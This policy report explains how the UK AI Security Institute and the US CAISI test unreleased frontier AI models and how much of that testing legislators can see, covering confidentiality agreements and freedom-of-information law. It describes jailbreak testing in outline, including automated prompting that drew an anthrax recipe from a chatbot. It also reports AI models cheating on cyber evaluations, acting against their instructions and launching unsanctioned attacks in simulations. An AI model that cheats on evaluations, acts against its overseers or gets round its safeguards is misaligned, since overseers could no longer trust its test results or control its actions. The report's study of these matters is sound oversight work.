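# What Lawmakers Learn from Government Testing of Unreleased AI Models

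## What do the UK and US institutes test, and who is meant to learn from it?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give them access under voluntary agreements, often before release. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Much of what they find stays confidential because it is commercially sensitive or could help an attacker. Legislators in London and Washington have to decide whether and how to regulate the same companies. How much they can learn from the testing depends first on what the two institutes are, how they run tests and who receives the results.

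### The British institute

The British government created AISI, first called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and announced it at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The idea dated back to a Downing Street meeting earlier that year, according to a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. At that meeting, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI progress had surprised even them.

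Ministers made the formal case to Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They argued that the companies building advanced systems did most of the evaluation themselves, and that no outsider could verify the results. They added that only a government could run some tests, because those tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons and attackers. The institute's mission was to keep sudden leaps in AI from catching Britain and the rest of the world off guard. It would not be a regulator, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or aim to designate any system "safe".

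On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Under the plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus mainly on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

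Kyle insisted that the work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. They were only partly right, because the 2023 paper had put biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the first priorities for evaluation. Some research on social effects has continued, including a study of how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions. But an MP who wants to know whether a new model discriminates should not expect a definite answer from the institute's tests.

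AISI was still a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at the end of November 2026, according to its website, so it is part of a ministry and lacks the separate standing of a regulator. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, including former intelligence officers, academics and people from technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. The October 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry's trade body, techUK. Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in the spring. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

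### The American centre

The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a different mission.

NIST's official page in November 2026, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems and represents the United States abroad against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary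 regulation. The tests would be familiar to a British official, but AISI's founding paper has no real counterpart to the centre's trade role.

The long title on that page is the centre's newest. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order defined the new term to cover the same technologies as the old, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The centre has since become CAISSI, with a second S. Its agreements with developers and most of its published assessments predate the change and use the more familiar name, CAISI.

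The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Its leadership has also been unsteady. In April 2026 one director lost the post within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

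The centre's place in government has also become less clear. Formally it belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, so the details may be wrong, but both suggest a shift towards the White House. In June the House science committee had advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a president can reshape the centre largely at will.

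CAISI is not the only American agency involved in testing models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before wider release. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and NIST is only consulted on the scheme's design, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). An American legislator who wants to know what the government has learned about a model may therefore have to ask more than one agency, including an intelligence agency.

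### A test from start to finish

The fullest public description of how a test works is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute posted before its change of name. Some of it describes an aim rather than settled practice, and the institute's methods have surely changed since, but the sequence it describes is still the best available guide.

Before a model arrives, staff map the ways it could contribute to real harm, then design tests around them. They also write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report in advance. Each company and each test has a code name, and only people on a named list have access to the details.

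The developer then grants access, and the institute begins what official texts call pre-deployment testing. How much the testing can find depends heavily on what the developer provides.

| Kind of access | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Public version | How the product behaves for ordinary users, and a baseline for comparison with later models |
| Early version | What a coming model can do, though the version that finally goes on sale may differ |
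| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model is capable of when refusals and filters are out of the way |
| Internal information | What the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards it plans to use |

The UK institute, AISI, asks for a "helpful only" version of a model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as well as the version the public will get. Comparing the two lets testers distinguish what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give US testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. However, AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained, according to the New York Times.

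The tests themselves fall into four main areas.

- For chemical and biological risks, testers put long sets of questions to the model, and a second model marks the answers against rubrics that experts have written. In some studies they also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.
- Cyber tests often take the form of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text. In the spring of 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.
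- Tests of autonomy measure whether a system can carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that might limit human oversight.
- Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's refusals.

The New York Times reporter watched one of the safeguard tests. Four AISI staff asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

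AISI sorts its tests into tiers because time is short. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, a second tier adds manual work by experts and takes another one to two weeks. The third tier involves full attacks by experts and sometimes studies on human volunteers, and can take several more weeks. A model that caused concern at every tier could therefore take five weeks or longer to test, unless the stages overlapped. That is longer than the 30 days in the American order, which is one reason to read early results with caution. AISI itself has low confidence that the lightest tier shows the most a model can do.

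The findings then go back to the developer, ideally before release. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, told the New York Times. The main benefit for the company is that experts attack its product for free and it gets a chance to repair the weak points.

Publication is a separate decision, so a public report may not follow a test. Staff have already drafted a report before the test begins, so the effort of writing one can hardly be the main obstacle. Publication can also be quick. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days later. But AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain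 agencies and companies.

Neither institute licenses or blocks models at any point in this sequence, and companies take part by choice. The American order of June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. AISI thinks the science is too young for a test to certify that a model is safe. A developer can read an alarming result and release the model anyway. Legislators would have to write a law to give anyone the power to stop the release.

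### Four audiences

Developers learn the most from a test, and usually learn it first. Ministers and officials come next, because AISI is part of a ministry and works with the national security agencies, while CAISI convenes a task force of experts from across the federal government who can take part in evaluations. Legislators (MPs and peers in Britain, members of Congress in the United States) have less direct access to the results. The public is the widest audience and in one respect the hardest to inform, because rival companies and people with bad intentions can also read anything published.

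Official plans for sharing the results say little about legislators as a separate group. In its 2023 paper, the British government promised to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. The list does not name Parliament, although ministers presented the paper to it. "Policymakers" may include MPs, but in practice the word often means ministers and their officials. CAISI's May 2026 announcement mentions voluntary product improvements and "a clear understanding in government", but not Congress.

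Findings can still reach legislators through a minister. On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day he quoted their conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and his office published the four-page letter. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. MPs heard this warning because the prime minister chose to pass it on, and it was an overall judgement about the direction of the technology. A committee would have needed more information to learn which model had done what, and in which test.

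Trying a chatbot on their phones is a poor way for legislators to learn what a model can do. The system in the anthrax test would have refused an MP who asked it for a recipe, and the MP might reasonably have felt reassured. It gave the recipe only after a specialist team attacked it with the team's own software. MPs also cannot try a model that is not on sale. Mythos was still available to only about 200 organisations two months after its announcement, according to Mondaq.

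Outside researchers fill part of the gap. Academics in Italy, for instance, got a model to give bomb-making instructions by phrasing the request as poetry. But outside researchers mostly work on models that the public can already use, and they rarely have a version without safeguards. Legislators' two main sources on unreleased or unrestricted models are the institutes and the developer, which has a product to sell.

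That evidence also loses value quickly. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model may appear in an open-weight model, without any company's safeguards, before a parliament has finished debating a bill about it.

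## What do the testing agreements and the law keep confidential?

Developers give AISI and CAISI access to their models by agreement, and those agreements are the most likely place to find rules on who may see the results. The British government has published three memoranda with AI companies, but they deal mainly with economic cooperation. Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published the terms of testing. Legislators can read the general law on official information, but they cannot check what officials have promised the companies.

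| Date | Parties | Subject | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 onwards | AISI and Google DeepMind | Testing of DeepMind's most capable models | None known |
| 29 August 2024 | CAISI (under its earlier name) with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release | None known |
| By February 2025 | AISI and Anthropic | Research on capabilities and security risks | None known |
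| 13 February 2025 | UK government and Anthropic | Mostly economic cooperation | Yes |
| By July 2025 | AISI and OpenAI | An "existing partnership" | None known |
| 21 July 2025 (published) | UK government and OpenAI | Mostly economic cooperation | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 (published) | UK government and Google DeepMind | Public services, science and AI security | Yes |
| 5 May 2026 | AISI and Microsoft | Research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards | None known |
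| 5 May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release, and research | None known |
| By 5 May 2026 | CAISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements | None known |

### What Britain has published

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do and usually creates no legal duty. All three published British memoranda are expressly "voluntary, not legally binding".

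Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the earliest memorandum the day before Kyle announced AISI's change of name. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is mostly about online public services, supply chains and start-ups. In one paragraph the parties agree to continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, "through Anthropic's partnership with AI Security Institute". That paragraph contains nothing about testing before release or what happens to results.

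DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is similar. It covers the use of AI in government and possible investment in British data centres, and only its last section deals with security. Under that section, the parties may expand OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and set up "a new technical information sharing programme". They may also work together "to deepen knowledge across government around evolving model capabilities and risks". This is the closest the three memoranda come to a provision on sharing findings with other departments, but it is optional and does not identify the departments or the information they would receive.

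Google DeepMind's memorandum makes the strongest commitment on testing. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The two sides also plan to exchange technical information on signs that AI progress is speeding up, on economic effects and on emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months. Its only rule on handling information requires the parties to follow data privacy law and not to process personal data without a separate agreement. This rule does not cover whether AISI may publish findings about a model.

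None of the three has a clause on whether test results are confidential, who owns them, whether the developer can review a report before publication, or whether findings can be passed to a foreign government. Those are the terms a legislator would most want to read. A confidentiality clause could stop AISI from answering a committee's question about a named model. If the developer owns the results, AISI may need its permission to release them. A right of review would let a company check a report for dangerous detail or trade secrets, but depending on the wording, the company might also be able to delay or soften the report.

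Ministers treat the memoranda and the testing as separate matters. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, told Parliament that the government had signed the memoranda "to support industry cooperation". His written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's research with the same companies separately. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports the department's reply to an information request from a consultancy called Valliance. Seven months after the OpenAI memorandum was announced, the department said it had "not undertaken any trials" under it. Yet within weeks of that report AISI published an evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the testing evidently runs under some other arrangement.

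### The British testing terms nobody has published

The clearest sign that separate terms exist comes from Google DeepMind. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI to test its most capable models since the institute began in November 2023. That was two years before the memorandum, which therefore cannot have been the original basis for the testing.

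The published memoranda are also "without prejudice to" binding agreements, meaning that they don't affect any that exist. Lawyers often add that phrase as a precaution, so it does not prove that there are binding agreements on testing. But it is hard to believe that a company would give a government an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, without a written promise of confidentiality. AISI's code names and restricted lists also suggest that such promises exist. Most likely, the two sides have signed binding confidentiality agreements, or contracts with confidentiality clauses, that neither has released.

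Isaac and Larter also said that, under the wider research partnership, Google DeepMind would share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with AISI and the two would produce joint reports and publications. Joint authorship normally gives both sides a say over the text. That is reasonable for research on, say, how to monitor a model's reasoning, but it would be more awkward for a report that a product had failed a safety test. The company did not make clear whether joint authorship also applies to testing.

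The public record of AISI's partnership with Microsoft consists of two announcements from 5 May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* briefly describes work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, on safeguards, and on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, then links to Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* is longer, but it also describes the subjects of the work without giving any terms. Microsoft promised to "share what we learn" as the partnerships progress, but did not say whether AISI may publish something that Microsoft would rather keep private.

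### The American agreements

The American record is thinner because the government has not released the text of any agreement. The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

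By then 16 companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop reported that the memoranda went further than those commitments because they allowed the government to review the models.

Those two agreements, from 2024, are now out of date, so obtaining them would not reveal the present terms. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials did not explain whether the changes made it easier or harder to publish results.

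The May announcement says evaluators from other agencies can take part, so the agreements must allow at least some sharing within government. NIST added that the agreements "support information-sharing", but did not specify who shares with whom. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, so the government may have its own reasons to withhold a result that the company would be happy to publish. These terms govern a good deal of work, since CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

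Microsoft says it plans to develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" with NIST for testing AI systems. If a company and an agency write a set of test questions together, their agreement would normally settle who may release the questions or the scores that models achieve on them. Neither Microsoft nor NIST has disclosed those terms.

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The details of any one test would be sensitive, but a framework is a set of general rules, and keeping all of it secret leaves Congress without a public standard for judging individual tests.

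### Would American law treat the results as joint research?

One legal form the agreements can take, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), carries unusually strong confidentiality protection. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together on research. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not give the partner money. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s so that companies could work with government scientists without losing control of their commercial secrets.

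The law bars officials from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that they receive from the company during the work. It also lets the head of the laboratory withhold information that the project itself produces, for up to five years, if it would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. The laboratory can withhold this information even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that gives the public a right to government documents.

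Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model on 100 hacking tasks and the model completes 60. The company supplied the model, but government staff produced the score. Under ordinary freedom of information law, officials would struggle to argue that they had obtained the score from the company. Under a CRADA, they could treat it as if the company had supplied it and withhold it for five years. CAISI was only three years old in November 2026, so five years of protection would cover every result it had produced.

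The developers' agreements may not be CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, and the spokesperson in May 2026 used the same term for the updated versions. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) did use the word CRADA for an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for running evaluations on confidential data. If the developers had signed CRADAs too, NIST would have had little reason to avoid the word.

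That evidence is modest, though. Press officers often prefer a plain word such as "agreement", and CRADAs exist to support the sort of joint research that Microsoft describes. A company could also have signed both a general memorandum and a CRADA for a particular project. Any member of Congress who obtained the agreements should check early whether any of them are CRADAs, since that affects how long CAISI can lawfully withhold its own findings.

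### What a British request would meet

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers AISI because AISI is part of a government department. Anyone can ask for a document, and officials normally have 20 working days to reply. They can refuse on several grounds, and the strength of each depends on whether the request is for a company's information, the testing agreement or AISI's results.

Section 41 protects information given to a public body in confidence, if disclosure would allow the person who gave it, or anyone else, to bring a successful legal claim. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not apply the Act's usual test of whether the public interest favours disclosure. But judges consider the public interest when they decide whether a breach of confidence is lawful, so some weighing still takes place. A developer's account of its safeguards, or the results of its internal tests, would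 fit section 41 well.

The exemption for information provided in confidence fits the testing agreements poorly. In 2006 the Information Tribunal considered a request for Derry City Council's agreement with Ryanair and held that a concluded contract is not normally information that one side has obtained from the other, because both sides made it. The same reasoning should apply to a signed testing agreement, although parts of it might reveal something confidential that the company had supplied. AISI's own scores are not obviously information obtained from a developer either, so officials who wanted to withhold them would probably need a different exemption.

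Section 43 is the exemption most likely to apply. It covers trade secrets and any information, whoever produced it, whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. A bad safety result just before a product launch could cost a developer money, but officials must weigh the public interest before using this exemption. They would have a weaker case for withholding the result once the product was on sale and the developer had fixed the fault.

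Two exemptions cover national security. Section 24 allows officials to withhold information where this is necessary to safeguard national security, again subject to the public interest. A step-by-step account of how to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot would plainly qualify. Section 23 covers anything that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them, without requiring proof of harm or any weighing of the public interest. The National Cyber Security Centre, one of AISI's partners, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so a harmless paragraph in an AISI report could become exempt just because the centre contributed it.

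Under section 35, government departments can also withhold information about the formulation of policy. This would help the government withhold an AISI briefing on whether to introduce a licensing law, but it would help less with the test results behind the briefing, because officials must give particular weight to the public interest in releasing factual background. Once ministers have made the decision, section 35 no longer covers the statistical information that informed it. Test scores might count as statistical information, but a tribunal would have to decide.

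Joint work with the Americans gives the government another ground for withholding results, because Section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act protects confidential information that Britain has obtained from another state. A result that came from CAISI would therefore be harder to obtain than the same result from AISI's own staff. The Act also exempts unfinished research that someone plans to publish, if early release would cause harm.

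A requester who is refused can ask the department to review its decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and then appeal to a tribunal. This can take many months, sometimes years, so a requester might win a dispute over a model's results after the developer has stopped selling the model. The Valliance request does not show how these exemptions would work in practice, because Valliance did not ask for AISI's testing agreements or results.

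### What an American request would meet

In the United States, by contrast, officials can withhold properly classified information under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, and courts tend to defer to them on national security. CAISI can test models in classified settings, so it could keep the most worrying results from requesters by testing there.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. The Supreme Court broadened it in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Many courts had previously asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

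The secret agreements therefore have a direct legal effect. If CAISI has promised a developer confidentiality, that promise helps CAISI refuse a request for whatever the developer handed over. The requester would have to argue against an agreement they had probably never seen.

Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, such as advice from CAISI to the commerce secretary. If the agreements are CRADAs, Exemption 3 also applies, because it protects information that another statute allows or requires officials to withhold. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime, punishable by prison, for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without authority. An official who was unsure whether releasing a result was legal would therefore have a reason to keep it private.

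These four exemptions have no general public interest test like the British one. But agencies must release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016 they have also had to foresee some harm before withholding information, unless another law forbids its release. Congress has its own right to information, so its committees do not need to make requests under the Act.

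A records request might also fail because of where the documents are. The Act applies to NIST and the Commerce Department, but not to White House offices whose only function is to advise the president. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office. Depending on the office, advice that would once have stayed in a Commerce Department file could end up in a file the public has no right to request.

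The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Act for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that is subject to the Act, then refused in writing to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The request did not cover CAISI's agreements or the results for any model, so the refusal does not settle how the government would answer a request for those. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants that more sensitive material, because a well-resourced organisation went to court and still did not get the key rules.

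### What London and Washington may share

The two institutes have agreements with the developers and with each other. On 2 April 2024 they announced a memorandum to test advanced models jointly, share research and model access, and transfer staff, according to AISI. FedScoop described the aim as a common approach to testing.

Sharing model access is the most significant of these, since it would in principle let one institute give the other access to a model it had received. But each institute would also have to keep its promises to the developer, and a memorandum between two governments cannot release AISI from a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic. Whether the institutes can exchange a particular model or result therefore depends partly on their unpublished agreements with companies.

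CAISI and AISI have certainly worked together on named companies' systems. In September 2025 CAISI reported that its research with AISI had led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. For details, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts on the companies' websites, so the public had to learn the specifics of two governments' testing from the companies that were tested.

The governments' more recent technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, lists best practices in measurement, a better understanding of advanced models and exchanges of staff in its passage on the institutes. That passage does not repeat the aim of sharing access to models, but the list was not meant to be complete, so the omission may mean little.

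In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also refused to give Protect Democracy the documents. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and claimed that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the reports of the request.

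Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, which had tested the first Mythos five months earlier. Anthropic made the new model available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

None of the published British memoranda gives ministers a legal remedy in such a case. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is the firmest of the three, but it is voluntary. Although the reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, the White House could ask the same of Google, which is also an American company.

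## How much of the testing is published?

AISI and CAISI both publish some of their results, including results for a few models they tested before release. Neither publishes a full list of its tests, so finding the published share means comparing the totals the institutes have announced with the reports on their websites.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total | More than 30 models tested, by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations completed, by 5 May 2026 |
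| Published reports naming a tested model, by the same date | 3 reports on 5 models | 5 reports on 7 models |
| American models among those | 5 | 2 |
| Published reports naming a tested model, by the end of October 2026 | 10 reports on 13 models | 6 reports on 8 models |

The AISI column counts posts on AISI's website whose title or summary names a model the institute tested, plus its August 2026 report on an incident during testing. Including posts that name models only in their detailed results could add a few to the count. The CAISI column counts NIST's published evaluations of particular models and leaves out models used only for comparison. Three reports that the institutes wrote together appear in both columns.

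The announced totals are not strictly comparable with the number of published reports. AISI counts models, while CAISI counts evaluations, and CAISI may evaluate one model several times, such as before and after its release. A single report can also cover several models, as CAISI's first report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek did.

CAISI's total is also ambiguous. NIST described the agreements with developers and then said CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations". If that means only evaluations under the agreements, the reports on Chinese models don't count, and the public has seen two reports from more than 40 evaluations. If it means everything CAISI has tested, the public has seen five reports.

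On this count, AISI had published named results for fewer than one in six of the models it had tested by December 2025. Not every test is worth a report, since few people would gain from reading the results of an automated check on an early version that the developer later replaced.

The models named in AISI's reports also come from very few companies, and all ten American ones are from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing since November 2023, but no Gemini model appears in the titles or summaries on AISI's website.

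| Date | Institute | Models named | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | AISI | None (five models with colour names) | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards |
| 19 November 2024 | AISI and CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards |
| 18 December 2024 | AISI and CAISI | o1 | Biology, cyber, software |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship |
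| 26 November 2025 | AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Whether models act against their instructions |
| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, censorship |
| 18 December 2025 | AISI | None (trends across models) | Two years of results |
| April 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance, cost |
| Late April or early May 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber |
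| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber |
| 4 August 2026 | AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Incident during testing |
| 28 September 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| 23 October 2026 | AISI | Mythos 5 | Causes of the incident |

### Results without names

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, just before an AI summit in Seoul. It had tested five large language models in April, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Several answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training, according to *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*. Several could also solve hacking exercises meant for school pupils, but they struggled with university-level ones. All five were vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks",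 which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

The colours let readers follow one model from test to test without knowing who made it. The need for confidentiality is hard to see, because AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) makes clear that all five models were already publicly available. Readers could have bought access to all five but couldn't have told which results belonged to which model.

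In the same progress report, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, confirmed that the institute had already tested a frontier model before its release. He did not name the model or give any results, but promised to "share more in due course". Six months later, AISI published its first report on pre-release tests of a named model, which was already on sale by then.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was much broader, combining two years of testing on cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The UK government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described it as AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced systems were changing. Ministers said they wanted to improve public understanding and would use the report to inform policy.

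AISI reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful biological requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This is useful evidence that safeguards can improve quickly when a company works on them. But AISI did not name the models, so readers could not tell whether one company had improved its safeguards or two companies' safeguards had always differed.

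An MP deciding whether AI in general needs a new law may learn more from a two-year trend than from one company's score. One drawback of publishing anonymised results is that a committee preparing to question a particular company can't tell which results are that company's.

### The named reports on American models

AISI and CAISI published their first report on a named American model on 19 November 2024. They had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with earlier ones, so that readers could see whether a score showed an increase in ability. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards.

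The safeguards section contained the results least favorable to Anthropic. The American team used publicly available jailbreaks, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The British team added its own jailbreaks and also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and they warned against treating them as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

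The joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December 2024. In the American team's hacking tests, o1 solved 45% of the exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The extra successes were mostly in cryptography. The report did not cover safeguards, so readers could not compare o1's refusals with Claude's, which the institutes had reported in November were easy to get past.

For nearly a year after that, AISI published no report whose title or summary named a model it had tested. Then in November 2025 it described its tests of three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5, to see whether they would act against their users' or developers' intentions. AISI published that post two days after Anthropic released the finished Opus 4.5.

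The 2026 reports on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about hacking. Mythos Preview continued the trend on capture-the-flag exercises but improved significantly on simulated attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those attacks.

AISI also tests whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but neither report was about those risks. An MP who read both would not know whether AISI had run those tests on the models and, if so, whether it had found nothing or something too sensitive to publish. A sentence listing the areas tested would have shown whether the tests were run, without revealing dangerous details.

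Hacking scores are also easy to misread. In the summer of 2026 AISI showed that raising the limit on the computing power a model may use changes its measured ability and how fast the whole field appears to advance. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A percentage quoted in a parliamentary debate means little unless the speaker knows how much computing power the testers allowed and how they dealt with cheating.

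The reports that name a single American model have also come too late for readers to influence a release. The institutes published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic launched it, and their findings on o1 thirteen days after OpenAI launched it. Mythos Preview was an exception because Anthropic had withheld it from the public when AISI published its report.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

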